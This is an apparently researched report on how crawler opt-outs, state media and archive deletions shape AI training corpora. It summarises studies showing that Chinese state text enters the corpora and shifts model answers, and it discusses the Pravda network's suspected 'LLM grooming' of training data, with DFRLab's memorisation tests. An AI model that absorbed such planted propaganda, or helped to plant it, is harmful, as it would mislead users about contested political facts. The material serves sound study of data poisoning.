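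In January 2026 Nieman Lab searched a database of robots.txt files from 1,167 news sites for four crawler names associated with the Internet Archive. It found that 241 sites barred at least one of the crawlers, and that USA Today Co. owned about 80% of those sites. By May the total had risen to 382 sites, 342 of them local outlets, according to *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026). The sites are in ten countries, but 93% are in the United States, and many belong to five of the country's seven largest local news publishers. A few parent companies may therefore have made most of these decisions.

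Part of the increase may have come about because the reporters added an archive crawler called Heritrix to their list and checked more sites by hand between the two analyses. Some of the refusals may also have no effect. Mark Graham told the reporters that the Wayback Machine does not use three crawler names that are attributed to it online. They kept one of the three on their list because publishers block it, believing it belongs to the archive. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reports a separate count of 23 major news sites that block another of the three, ia_archiverbot. These counts are better evidence of publishers' wish to keep the archive out than of how much material it has lost.

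Publishers give different reasons for restricting archive access. The *New York Times* objects to the "unfettered access" that the archive offers, according to a statement reproduced in MediaPost's *Not In Our Back Yard*. Robert Hahn, who runs licensing at the *Guardian*, was more worried about the archive's API, which lets programs request data, than about the Wayback Machine, which he called "less risky" because its data is less well structured. The *Baltimore Banner* fears that chatbots will cite the wrong source for its articles, according to Hackaday (2026).

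Publishers also have a financial reason to refuse crawlers and archives. In July 2025 Alden Global Capital, which owns two of the five large chains, ran an editorial in more than 60 daily newspapers demanding that AI companies ask permission and pay. Both chains are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. The Conversation's *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive to stop AI crawling* (2026) describes publishers' back catalogues as in high demand for AI training. A free copy elsewhere could lower the price publishers can charge.

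Graham's published reply, Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), argues that the danger lies in losing the web rather than preserving it. The archive limits bulk use, works with Cloudflare to monitor bots, and allows only scholarship and research under its terms of use. An AI company could ignore those terms as easily as a publisher's. But as of May, no publisher had confirmed to Deck and Tameez that AI companies had scraped the Wayback Machine. The publishers' fear has some basis, since Oepen and colleagues openly built a large corpus partly from the archive's crawls. Still, the publishers are giving up a known benefit to prevent a harm that none of them has documented.

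### Which sites leave and which stay

If all kinds of site refused crawlers equally, a crawl would shrink but its composition would change little. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether different kinds of news outlet refuse equally, using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of accuracy and political slant for 3,668 outlets.

| Rating of the outlet | Share barring GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
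| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found a similar gap. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The two results are not fully independent, because both rely on the same organisation's ratings. Those ratings involve human judgement and mostly cover English-language outlets. Popularity does not explain the whole gap. Of the 14 working misinformation sites among the world's 10,000 most popular sites, ten did not completely ban any AI crawler.

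These blocks could raise the share of misinformation sites in a crawl. The researchers' list contained 3,299 working reputable sites and 672 working misinformation sites, so misinformation sites made up 17% of the total. In May 2025, 48.3% of the reputable sites barred CCBot, compared with 3.1% of the misinformation sites. If these rates hold for the whole list, misinformation sites would make up more than a quarter of the sites still open to Common Crawl. Their share of the text could be quite different, since a daily newspaper may publish far more than a conspiracy site.

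Robots.txt files may also overstate how much more often reputable sites block AI crawlers than misinformation sites do. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's home page under a neutral name and then as ClaudeBot. Among sites that answered the first request, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused the second. When the researchers used the name Anthropic-AI, reputable sites refused more often than misinformation sites (18.0% versus 10.2%). Of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both crawler names, only one also disallowed them in its robots.txt. The researchers did not test the name CCBot, so it is unclear how many of these sites refuse Common Crawl.

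The text that reaches corpora has shifted in the direction one would expect from the surveys. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti classified sites by whether Democrats or Republicans shared their links on Twitter. In September 2022, 2.6% of sites with balanced audiences and 3.0% of sites with strongly partisan audiences barred CCBot. By 2025, 18.5% of the balanced sites barred GPTBot, compared with about 7% of the partisan sites on either side. The pattern for CCBot was similar. Between 2020 and 2025, the partisan sites' share of the text in FineWeb rose from 27.7% to 31.0%.

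The researchers do not claim that refusal caused the rise, and their comparison starts three years before OpenAI announced GPTBot. The size of the shift is uncertain, because another comparison in the paper, between the periods before and after 2023, gives much larger relative increases of 54.6% for sites on the left and 43.5% for those on the right. Refusal by independent newspapers could also contribute to the shift towards state-controlled outlets that other researchers have measured.

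The share of FineWeb text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rates as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since, despite fears that it would fall. But more than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from domains that had barred Common Crawl from the same pages by August 2025. Developers still have the old copies but cannot refresh them through Common Crawl. A model trained on many releases could therefore learn from a good newspaper's reporting up to 2023 but from worse sources about later events. An overall quality score would not reveal this, because it does not measure how recent a page is.

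### Who can license the missing text

Refusing a crawler is often a publisher's opening position in a negotiation. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post*, *Bild* and *Le Monde* all allow OpenAI's crawlers and block others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing agreements. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* that the Brazilian newspaper *Folha* settled a lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal in June 2026. Publishers are also organising through SPUR, a coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news. It gained more than 40 members in October, including the *New York Times*, the *Economist* and the news agency AFP, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*.

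Companies that can afford licences can use them to get text that sites withhold from crawlers, but nobody outside those companies knows how much of it they have licensed. A site that lets in OpenAI's crawler may have agreed to training, to quotation in search results, or to both. Open models have no comparable option because the makers of an open corpus give the text away. Publishers would have to license free redistribution, which would undercut their sales to everyone else.

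Academic researchers lose access too. Longpre and colleagues point out that many sites now ban all crawlers because listing each AI company's crawlers is too much work, and that more than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl.

### Checking later edits

Publishers can change their own archives. Fortune (2026) argues that third-party copies can help hold outlets accountable when they revise a story after publication. Suppose the *Courier* had barred the Wayback Machine in January 2021, two months before it published its report on the dye works. When it softened the report in 2022, the Wayback Machine would have had no earlier version for comparison. Common Crawl might have had one, but nobody could have relied on that.

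Sites that refuse one of these organisations often refuse the other. In Longpre and colleagues' audit, 83.4% of sites that barred at least one other organisation also barred Common Crawl, and 32.3% also barred the Internet Archive. In 2024 the Internet Archive was therefore more likely than Common Crawl to have a recent copy. Refusals since then have removed that copy mainly for local news, where there may be no other outlet covering the same events. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in a part of New York State with little local news, told a petition's organisers that the work relies heavily on archived articles from defunct newspapers.

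The archive was never a complete safeguard against the loss of web pages. About a quarter of pages sampled across a decade have disappeared, and the archive found that it had saved roughly 15% of those, according to the Internet Archive's *A Thank You to Journalists Supporting the Wayback Machine* (2026).

The amount of evidence lost depends on how a publisher refuses the archive. If the publisher successfully blocks the archive's crawler, the archive makes no copy for anyone to recover later. According to WIRED, the *Guardian* hides its articles from the archive's users but does not block the crawler. The archive may still hold the original wording of articles that ordinary readers cannot look up there.

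## Governments that fill the crawl with their own text

The publishers that refuse crawlers mostly make their money by selling their text. A government that runs a news agency has already paid for its text and wants as many people as possible to read it, so it has little reason to put up a paywall or block crawlers. According to a memo from the Washington think tank FDD (2026), chatbots that search the web while answering often send users to state media because prominent Western outlets are behind paywalls and mostly block AI companies' crawlers. The same difference in access shapes the crawls used for training data, without an attack on any system.

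Suppose that after the *Courier*'s report, the environment ministry issues a statement that the river is safe. Forty councils, schools and trade associations copy the statement onto their own pages, alongside different notices. A crawler may collect all forty pages, and deduplication may keep many of them because the notices differ. The *Courier*'s report is on one page, which the crawler can collect only if the newspaper allows it.

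### State media in the open corpora

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* measured how much text state outlets supply directly. The researchers started from State Media Monitor, a database of state and public media rated by funding, ownership and editorial control. They matched the outlets to 1,183 web addresses and extracted every page from those addresses in FineWeb and FineWeb-2. After they dropped the smallest countries and languages, their dataset, WORLDSTATEMEDIA, held 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. They count an outlet as controlled if it falls in the three most controlled of the database's seven levels, as the Russian broadcaster RT does. They count the rest, including the BBC, as independent.

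The 118 million articles include repeats because FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl release. Counting each address once leaves 58 million. The English part shrinks most, from 79 million to 21 million, so an English state-media article appears in the corpus almost four times on average. Models memorise repeated text more readily. The dataset also includes much that is clearly not propaganda, such as an item from Azerbaijan's state news agency on how bees make honey.

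Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. But state media is a tiny part of the web. Multiplying these percentages by state media's share of all English pages in FineWeb gives controlled outlets' share of all those pages, which is much smaller.

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | Early 2017 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.6% | 0.19% |
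| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.39% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.20% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets had a smaller share of English pages in 2025 than in early 2017. Independent public broadcasters almost disappeared, which was the larger change. The researchers acknowledge that shares of news pages alone would be a better measure, but they did not calculate them.

The controlled share rose in two main steps. One came in 2016, when it went from 36.0% to 59.8% between two consecutive crawl releases. The number of controlled pages more than doubled, while the number of independent pages held steady. This seems more likely to reflect a change in which pages Common Crawl collected, because governments are unlikely to have doubled their output within weeks. The paper does not examine this explanation.

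### How opt-outs raised the controlled share

The controlled share rose from 67% in spring 2023 to about 80% in mid-2024 and 93% in June 2025. The number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled pages changed far less, so the researchers attribute this later rise to publishers opting out.

The controlled share of state media can rise without any government publishing anything new. If 60 of 100 state-media pages come from controlled outlets and 40 from independent ones, a ninefold fall in the independent pages leaves 40/9, or about 4.4. The controlled share is then 60/(60 + 4.4), or 93%, although the total amount of state media has fallen by more than a third.

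The paper's page counts roughly fit this account. They imply about 390,000 controlled and 180,000 independent pages in the spring 2023 release, and 350,000 controlled and 21,000 independent pages in the June 2025 release. The 2023 figures could be off by a quarter because the published percentages are rounded. The researchers inferred the cause from such counts, and other changes in the crawl may have contributed. But the timing matches the robots.txt surveys, in which far more reputable news sites barred Common Crawl's crawler in May 2025 than in September 2023. A few organisations could account for much of the fall in independent pages, since Australia, the United Kingdom, Canada and Ireland together supply 20.7 million of the independent English pages in the dataset.

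The researchers took each outlet's level of control from the 2025 edition of State Media Monitor and applied it to every year. Fixed labels ensure that the trend reflects page counts rather than reclassification, but they can misdescribe an outlet's past. The largest case is the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, which State Media Monitor moved from independent to controlled in 2025. That changed the category of about 9.2 million English pages, more than the 8.26 million from all of Russia's outlets. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises, from 33% to 82%, but the figure of 93% depends partly on a recent judgement about American broadcasters.

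### Languages with little text

State media supply a much larger share of the text in languages with few web pages.

| Language | State media's share of pages | Part of this from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
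| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

FineWeb-2 contains about 166,000 pages in Uyghur, so fewer than 30,000 pages make up the 17.8%. The same number would be about 0.005% of the Chinese pages. A high share means that one or two governments can supply much of a model's training text about their own conduct. It isn't necessarily harmful, because without public broadcasters, models would have even less Māori or Scottish Gaelic to learn from.

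Opposing governments can also publish very different amounts of text. A case study of Russian- and Ukrainian-controlled media covered 215,984 English articles from the Russian side and 4,066 from the Ukrainian side. The researchers used language models to extract factual statements and sorted them into 1,476 topics, more than 1,100 of which contained only Russian statements. Russian outlets supplied 95–99% of the statements in most topics about Crimea. They typically wrote that the peninsula rejoined Russia, while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia annexed it. The imbalance nearly vanished in the two countries' own languages, in which each side supplied about 430,000 statements. These figures leave out private Ukrainian newspapers and the foreign press, so training data drawn from the whole web would contain far more text critical of Russia than the comparison suggests.

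### Chinese state text on other people's sites

Counting pages by address misses text that has spread to other sites. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched for the text itself. The paper, published in *Nature* in May 2026, has six studies, starting with training data and ending with chatbots' answers.

For the first study, the researchers assembled two collections of text that the Chinese state had written or selected. One held 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from central government bodies. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared both with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl.

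They measured the overlap in runs of five words. If A and B are lists of how often each run occurs in two documents, the similarity is

A·B / (|A| × |B|).

If two documents each have 100 different runs and share 20 of them, they score 20/(10 × 10) = 0.2, the minimum the researchers required for a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs from the scripted articles. One judged that 86% of the pairs just above this minimum involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

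About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword, while documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. The paper reports 41 times as many matches as documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, but this compares copies found on any site with pages from only one. When the researchers used the same method to search for copied Wikipedia text, the ratio was about 12.

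Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents in the corpus. A filter that removed all of those sites would therefore leave about 88% of the matches, although the researchers' list of such sites is probably incomplete. The sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer. Most of the matched documents shared passages with the state texts rather than reprinting them in full, often on pages that combined several unrelated items. The researchers think the most common cause is that standard official wording spreads across the Chinese internet without anyone ordering each copy.

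WORLDSTATEMEDIA's figure for Chinese is 0.2% of pages, about an eighth of the other study's 1.64%. The studies used different corpora and different definitions of state text, but we would expect a gap in this direction if counts by web address miss most copies of state text.

### From the corpus to the model

Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised the text. The researchers selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of the state collections and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each phrase and compared the continuation with the original. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases nearly word for word, at least as high a rate as for the ordinary phrases. Many of the state phrases are slogans that recur in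 official documents. The result is good evidence that the wording was in the models' training data, but it does not show which site the wording came from.

In the third study, the researchers changed the training data themselves. They trained separate copies of Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta originally trained on very little Chinese text, on up to 64,000 more documents. One copy received scripted news, another received unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar subjects, and a third received random Chinese web pages without the state texts. Every copy then received the same instruction-following training in English. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether each copy's answers to 144 questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers.

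After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when the question was in Chinese. For example, when the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on random web pages both answered that it was. The copy trained on scripted news answered that it was not and called China's system a form of democracy. The effect also appeared in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean, both of which share some written characters with Chinese.

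The experiment shows that such text can influence a model, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The new articles came at the end of training, when they tend to have more influence, and the model had been trained on little other Chinese text. A developer would mix the same articles into a far larger corpus. The researchers got comparable results with the later Llama 3.1, but say they do not know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

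### The same question in two languages

If Chinese state text affects commercial models, it should do so most when people write to them in Chinese. In the fourth study, researchers tested this by putting the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English, then translating the answers into one language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer came from which prompt, judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When language models judged the answers, the rate for questions about China was 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

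Researchers may ask different questions from ordinary users, so the fifth study used 822 prompts from real ChatGPT users and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all of which mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The pattern was the same. The study also found that, in a sample of political requests to ChatGPT in Chinese, half were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, so any slant can end up in text that people circulate as their own.

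The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. The researchers asked models about each country's leaders and institutions in that language and in English, and compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. In countries with less press freedom, the models' answers were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. In the countries with the most press freedom, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly less so. The results were similar when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English.

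The paper's audits used models from 2023 and 2024, and the team has since repeated the main audits on models from 2026. *Model Audit*, a page on their companion site, reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and every other model tested still gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese. Solomon Messing, a co-author, reports a correlation of −0.89 across countries between press freedom and favourable local-language answers.

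Among other changes to the method, the new audits exclude questions that a model refused to answer in either language. *Cross-National Audit* reports that this removed 33.6% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's questions, compared with 2.5% of GPT-5.5's. The language gap also doesn't fully measure slant. DeepSeek V4 Pro's gap was small because its English answers were already strongly favourable to China.

Messing also reports that newer models complete far more of the state phrases from memory. A rise is plausible because larger models generally memorise more, but its size is uncertain because the prompts differed. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the newer models were told to continue the text without comment, whereas the results for older models come from the original prompts.

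### Other explanations and the question of intent

People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably for reasons unrelated to official scripts, and a model may imitate them. The Llama experiment offers some support for this, because even random Chinese web pages made the model's answers more favourable. Scripted news had a larger effect than either the random pages or unscripted news, which is the best evidence that the state's own wording matters. Ordinary Chinese text is an imperfect baseline, though, because censors have already removed some criticism from it.

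Developers may also give their models less safety and political-neutrality training in languages other than English. In the comparison of 37 countries, those with low press freedom may also be poorer or have less text in their language. To check whether models were simply more positive in some languages, Waight and colleagues asked about the United States and China instead, and found that the pattern was specific to the home country. This check does not rule out other differences between countries with and without a free press.

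The researchers say that no single study is decisive, but that state control of the media best explains the results of all six. The evidence is strongest that state text enters the corpus, because they could inspect the corpus directly. For commercial models, the causal link remains an inference because nobody outside the companies can train the same model without the state text.

The researchers believe that the influence has so far been "indirect and unintentional". The scripted articles support this view, because the party wrote them for newspaper readers between 2012 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, the team found signs that public health authorities also influence models' answers in this way. They expect an institution to have the most influence if it produces a lot of text, words its main ideas consistently,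 and writes in a language with little other text and few speakers elsewhere, and governments can now learn this from the paper.

### The Pravda network

Several research groups think the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, is deliberately targeting AI chatbots. The network republishes Russian state media and similar sources and writes nothing of its own, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). Pulse Z reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, counted as many as 23,000 articles a day, up from about 6,000 in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, concluded in March 2025 that the network was aiming at chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic now known as LLM grooming. The evidence for this aim is mostly indirect, and the network could also be publishing so many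 articles to crowd out other search results or to make a claim look as if many sources had confirmed it.

The best evidence that the articles could reach training data comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site's sitemap makes its pages easy for crawlers to find, and DFRLab thinks Common Crawl's software had also begun to rank the domain more highly. Links from well-connected sites would raise its rank. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), an earlier investigation by DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that X users attach to posts.

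Even if a single crawl release held all forty thousand pages that Common Crawl had captured from the Pravda network's English site, they would make up only 0.002% of the release. RT, Russia's official broadcaster, has more English text in an open corpus. WORLDSTATEMEDIA's case study alone includes more than 105,000 different English RT articles that had passed FineWeb's filters.

DFRLab tested whether a model had memorised propaganda, using the untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers entered the opening of an article and let the model continue. It reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had captured that article at least 17 times that year. The researchers could not run a useful test on the Pravda network, because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network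 published most of its articles.

Results for other campaigns varied. Common Crawl had captured nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the model reproduced none of the text DFRLab tried. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them, as happens with most training text. Glassbridge, a network of sites run by Chinese public-relations firms, loads its articles with scripts, so the copies DFRLab checked in Common Crawl were empty. Press releases on the same sites were in ordinary page code, and the model could reproduce one about a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary. It may have learned that text from another site, since press releases circulate widely.

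DFRLab predicts that the Pravda pages in Common Crawl will "almost certainly skew future LLM responses". Its audit shows that the pages are available to developers but does not measure their effect on a model. The prediction is more plausible for languages with little other text than for English, which has a vast amount of other reporting on the same events.

Most of the published evidence on the network concerns live search, in which a chatbot looks up pages while answering. NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. A peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised that report for not publishing all its questions, for using questions designed to evade safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. The study put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2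 in April 2025, several times each and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers cited a Pravda site to support a false claim.

Almost all the citations came in answers to narrow questions about details that only the Pravda sites had covered. The researchers found little sign of grooming and concluded that the chatbots were running into data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. The test was small, and newer models have replaced the ones it used. It also can't show how the network affects training data, because the chatbots could search the web. Grooming and data voids could both be at work, since an organisation that wanted to influence chatbots would have good reason to publish on subjects that nobody else covers.

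Live search can make openly state-run outlets influential as well. In an experiment on territorial disputes, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* gave four models state-media articles to consult. The models' agreement with Wikipedia about who holds a territory fell in 8 of 16 settings and rose in 2. The operator of a search tool can stop this immediately by blocking the sites, but that does not affect text a model has already learned.

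A direct test of the Pravda network's effect on training would need a model trained on crawls from 2025 or later, preferably one with a published corpus. The *Olmo 3* corpus is published, but its crawl data stops at the end of 2024, when Common Crawl had barely begun to collect the network's English pages.

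## Deleting pages after they have been copied

A person who dislikes what is online about them may try to delete pages instead of adding new ones. A site's owner can delete a page in a few seconds, but an archive, a crawler and several corpus makers may already have copies. Each would have to delete its own copy, and none is notified when the original is deleted.

| Deleted from | Who can delete it | What ends | What remains |
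|---|---|---|---|
| The live site | The site's owner | Readers and crawlers can no longer fetch the page | Archive snapshots, earlier crawl releases, corpora, trained models |
| A web archive | The archive's operator, usually at the owner's request | Readers can no longer look up old versions | Other archives, crawl releases, corpora and sometimes a hidden copy in the same archive |
| A crawl release | Common Crawl | Later users of that release do not get the page | Other releases that captured it, earlier downloads, corpora |
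| A derived corpus | The corpus's maker or host | New users of that corpus do not get the page | Other corpora, earlier downloads, trained models |

Suppose that in May 2020 the Aldmere dye works publishes a list of the solvents it stores beside the river. Common Crawl captures the page in August 2020 and again in spring 2023, and the Wayback Machine saves a snapshot in 2021. In February 2026 the dye works deletes the page from its site.

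Deleting the page does not change existing corpora. Because of their rules for duplicates, FineWeb could contain both captures, while *Olmo 3*'s corpus could contain only the one from 2023. A model trained on either corpus in 2027 could still learn the list, as could one trained on a new corpus built from all the old releases. A corpus built only from releases after February 2026 would not contain the list unless another site had copied it. A chatbot that searches the live web would stop finding the page much sooner, once search engines dropped it.

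Once the page was deleted, no later capture could correct any mistake in the 2023 list. If the page had stayed online, each new release could have captured it again, and the list would have appeared more times in corpora that keep one copy per release. Deleting a page early therefore makes it less common in training data but does not remove it entirely.

### Pages that disappear from the live web

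Most pages disappear because a company closes, a site changes its software or nobody renews a domain. In 2024 the Pew Research Center measured this loss using nearly a million pages that Common Crawl had captured between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, 38% of the pages from 2013 were gone, as were 8% of those from 2023. The ten-year figure is equivalent to a steady loss of 4.7% a year (0.953^10 ≈ 0.62), which is lower than 8%, so pages seem to disappear faster in their first year than later. Because Pew took its sample from Common Crawl, every page it found missing had been copied into a crawl release.

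Pages that journalists link to also disappear. A study of two million links in *New York Times* articles from 1996 to 2019 found that 25% were broken, according to Project Liberty's *Digital archives* (2024), a newsletter that the Internet Archive republished.

Governments also remove pages on purpose. In January 2025 US federal agencies began taking down pages to comply with President Trump's executive orders on gender identity and diversity programmes. Within days the *New York Times* had counted more than 8,000 missing pages across more than a dozen federal sites. On 11 February a federal judge, John Bates, ordered health agencies to restore pages that doctors relied on. The agencies did so but added a notice to some pages stating that the administration rejected the content. A crawler that visited one of those pages in March 2025 would have captured the same text as in December 2024,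 but with the notice added.

Archivists had expected some losses. The End of Term Web Archive, a joint project of libraries and the Internet Archive, has copied federal sites around the end of each presidential term since 2008. In February 2025 the Harvard Law School Library released a copy of more than 311,000 datasets from Data.gov, the federal government's data catalogue. Readers can still consult these copies, but they enter training data only if a developer chooses to use them.

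Much of the early Chinese web has disappeared less visibly. In 2024 the writer He Jiayan searched Baidu, China's main search engine, for pages about the businessman Jack Ma dated between 1998 and 2005. He found almost nothing, though Baidu may have stopped listing pages that still exist. China's internet regulator counted 3.9 million websites in 2023, down from 5.3 million in 2017. Companies have closed old forums and blogs that no longer earned money, and some owners have removed material that might offend censors, so nobody can say how much of the loss was political. Common Crawl dates only from 2007, so a page that vanished before then can survive only in the Internet Archive or another early collection, and few corpora draw on those.

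Politicians also edit their own records. In January 2024, the press release archive disappeared from the website of Elise Stefanik, then a member of Congress, after she came under scrutiny, according to Project Liberty. *The Use of Web Archives in Disinformation Research* (2023) describes how reporters in 2022 compared the live campaign site of Blake Masters, a US Senate candidate, with older snapshots and found that the campaign had removed statements about abortion and the 2020 election.

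An edit can delete a passage while leaving the page in place. In the summer of 2023, the *New York Times* published an article that listed death as the sixth way to cancel student debt. The newspaper later rewrote that item without a correction notice and kept the original publication date. Readers could establish what had changed because the Wayback Machine had saved several earlier versions. A developer who relied on the publication date would have treated the original and rewritten versions as equally old.

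Finding such edits by hand is slow. *The Use of Web Archives in Disinformation Research* describes a prototype, built by Lesley Frew, a researcher at Old Dominion University in Virginia, that searches a page's snapshots for words that later disappeared. A demonstration searched the campaign site of the politician George Santos for the word "jewish". The method works only if an archive captured the page both before and after the edit, which sometimes happens only because a person asked for it. After Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down over Ukraine in 2014, a reader archived a separatist leader's post that boasted of downing a plane. The post later disappeared from the live web.

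### Exclusion from the Wayback Machine

The owner of a deleted page may also ask the Internet Archive to remove the page's snapshots, which the archive calls exclusion. The owner sends the page's address, the period to exclude and the dates when they controlled the site. Staff review the request but guarantee no particular outcome, according to the Internet Archive's *How do I request to remove something from archive.org?*

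The archive's *Wayback Machine Exclusion Request*, the form for these requests, defines control as having held the domain, the hosting account or the social media account that posted the material. Being named on a page is usually not enough. The dye works could therefore ask the archive to exclude its own list of solvents, but not the *Courier*'s report of the leak. Copyright claims follow a separate procedure. The rules make exclusion more useful for hiding one's own past statements than other people's reporting.

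Site owners once had a quicker way to hide archived pages. According to inkdroid (2017), a blog that covers web archives, the Wayback Machine used to check a site's robots.txt both when crawling and when deciding which old snapshots to display. A newly added rule could therefore hide snapshots from any earlier year, even if the domain had changed hands. When a business closed, a company that acquired its domain often blocked all crawlers, which hid every snapshot of the previous owner's site.

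The archive received complaints about such cases almost daily, according to its post *Robots.txt meant for search engines don't work well for web archives* (2017). One reader commented that a cybersquatter had hidden the reader's former website by buying its domain. A few months before the post, the archive had stopped consulting robots.txt on US government and military sites, and it planned to extend the change. Under the old rule, a federal agency that deleted pages in 2025 could also have hidden every snapshot of them by editing its robots.txt file.

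Inkdroid opposed the change, arguing that robots.txt was an imperfect but necessary part of the conversation between publishers and archives and that abandoning it would be a step backwards. One site owner objected that the archive was retroactively publishing pages meant to be temporary. It is less clear how the archive's crawlers behave now. A 2021 update to *The googlebot monopoly* reported that the archive had begun to save pages despite a block in robots.txt. That is one person's observation, and hundreds of newspapers still list the archive's crawlers in their robots.txt files. In its instructions on exclusions, the archive tells site owners to write in and does not mention robots.txt.

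The earliest known exclusion from the Wayback Machine dates from 2002 and concerned xenu.net, a site critical of the Church of Scientology. In a statement headed *exclusions from the wayback machine*, the Internet Archive said it had removed material after the church's lawyers asserted ownership of it. The exclusion was no longer in force by February 2024, according to *List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine/Former exclusions* by Archive Team, a volunteer group that saves endangered websites.

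Lifting an exclusion does not always make all of a site's earlier captures visible again. Captures of the fact-checking site Snopes are visible again, but only from October 2021 onwards. The archive had excluded Blake Masters's site in 2018, and by 2024 the site's visible captures began in November 2019. GamingOnLinux, a games news site, once had captures going back to 2011 but now has no visible ones from before April 2024. Archive Team's list gives no reasons for these gaps, and the archive may still hold the missing captures without showing them.

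Some other archives have clearer procedures for what happens to a copy. According to the National Archives' *Removing content*, which covers the UK government's web archive, the archive withdraws a page as soon as a request arrives, and a panel that meets every other month may later make it public again. The University of Victoria in Canada lets owners end public online access to a copy, but scholars can still consult it on the premises, according to UVic Libraries' *Opt out of web archiving*.

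An exclusion from one archive does not affect copies in the others. In 2018 the computer scientist Michael Nelson checked disputed screenshots of a television presenter's former blog against snapshots in several archives, including that of the Library of Congress. An exclusion today would also not change *HPLT 3.0*, the large corpus built partly from the Internet Archive's crawls, because its makers already have the text. Exclusions mainly hurt people who want to check what a page used to contain.

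### The dispute over Common Crawl's old files

A newspaper can use robots.txt to keep Common Crawl's crawler away from new articles, but removing old articles from published releases has proved much harder. In July 2023 the *New York Times* asked Common Crawl to remove its articles. In its later lawsuit against OpenAI, the Times counted at least 16 million unique records from its sites in the archive. In November 2023 a Times spokesperson said the company was pleased that Common Crawl had complied.

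The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders, made a similar request in July 2024. Two months later it announced in *Common Crawl web archive stops illegal copying of Danish media houses' content* (2024) that Common Crawl had stopped copying the sites of several Danish media houses and would review its existing datasets to remove their content. In December, Common Crawl's lawyer wrote to the alliance that Common Crawl had removed about 50% of this content from the archive. Other publishers heard figures of 50%, 70% and then 80%.

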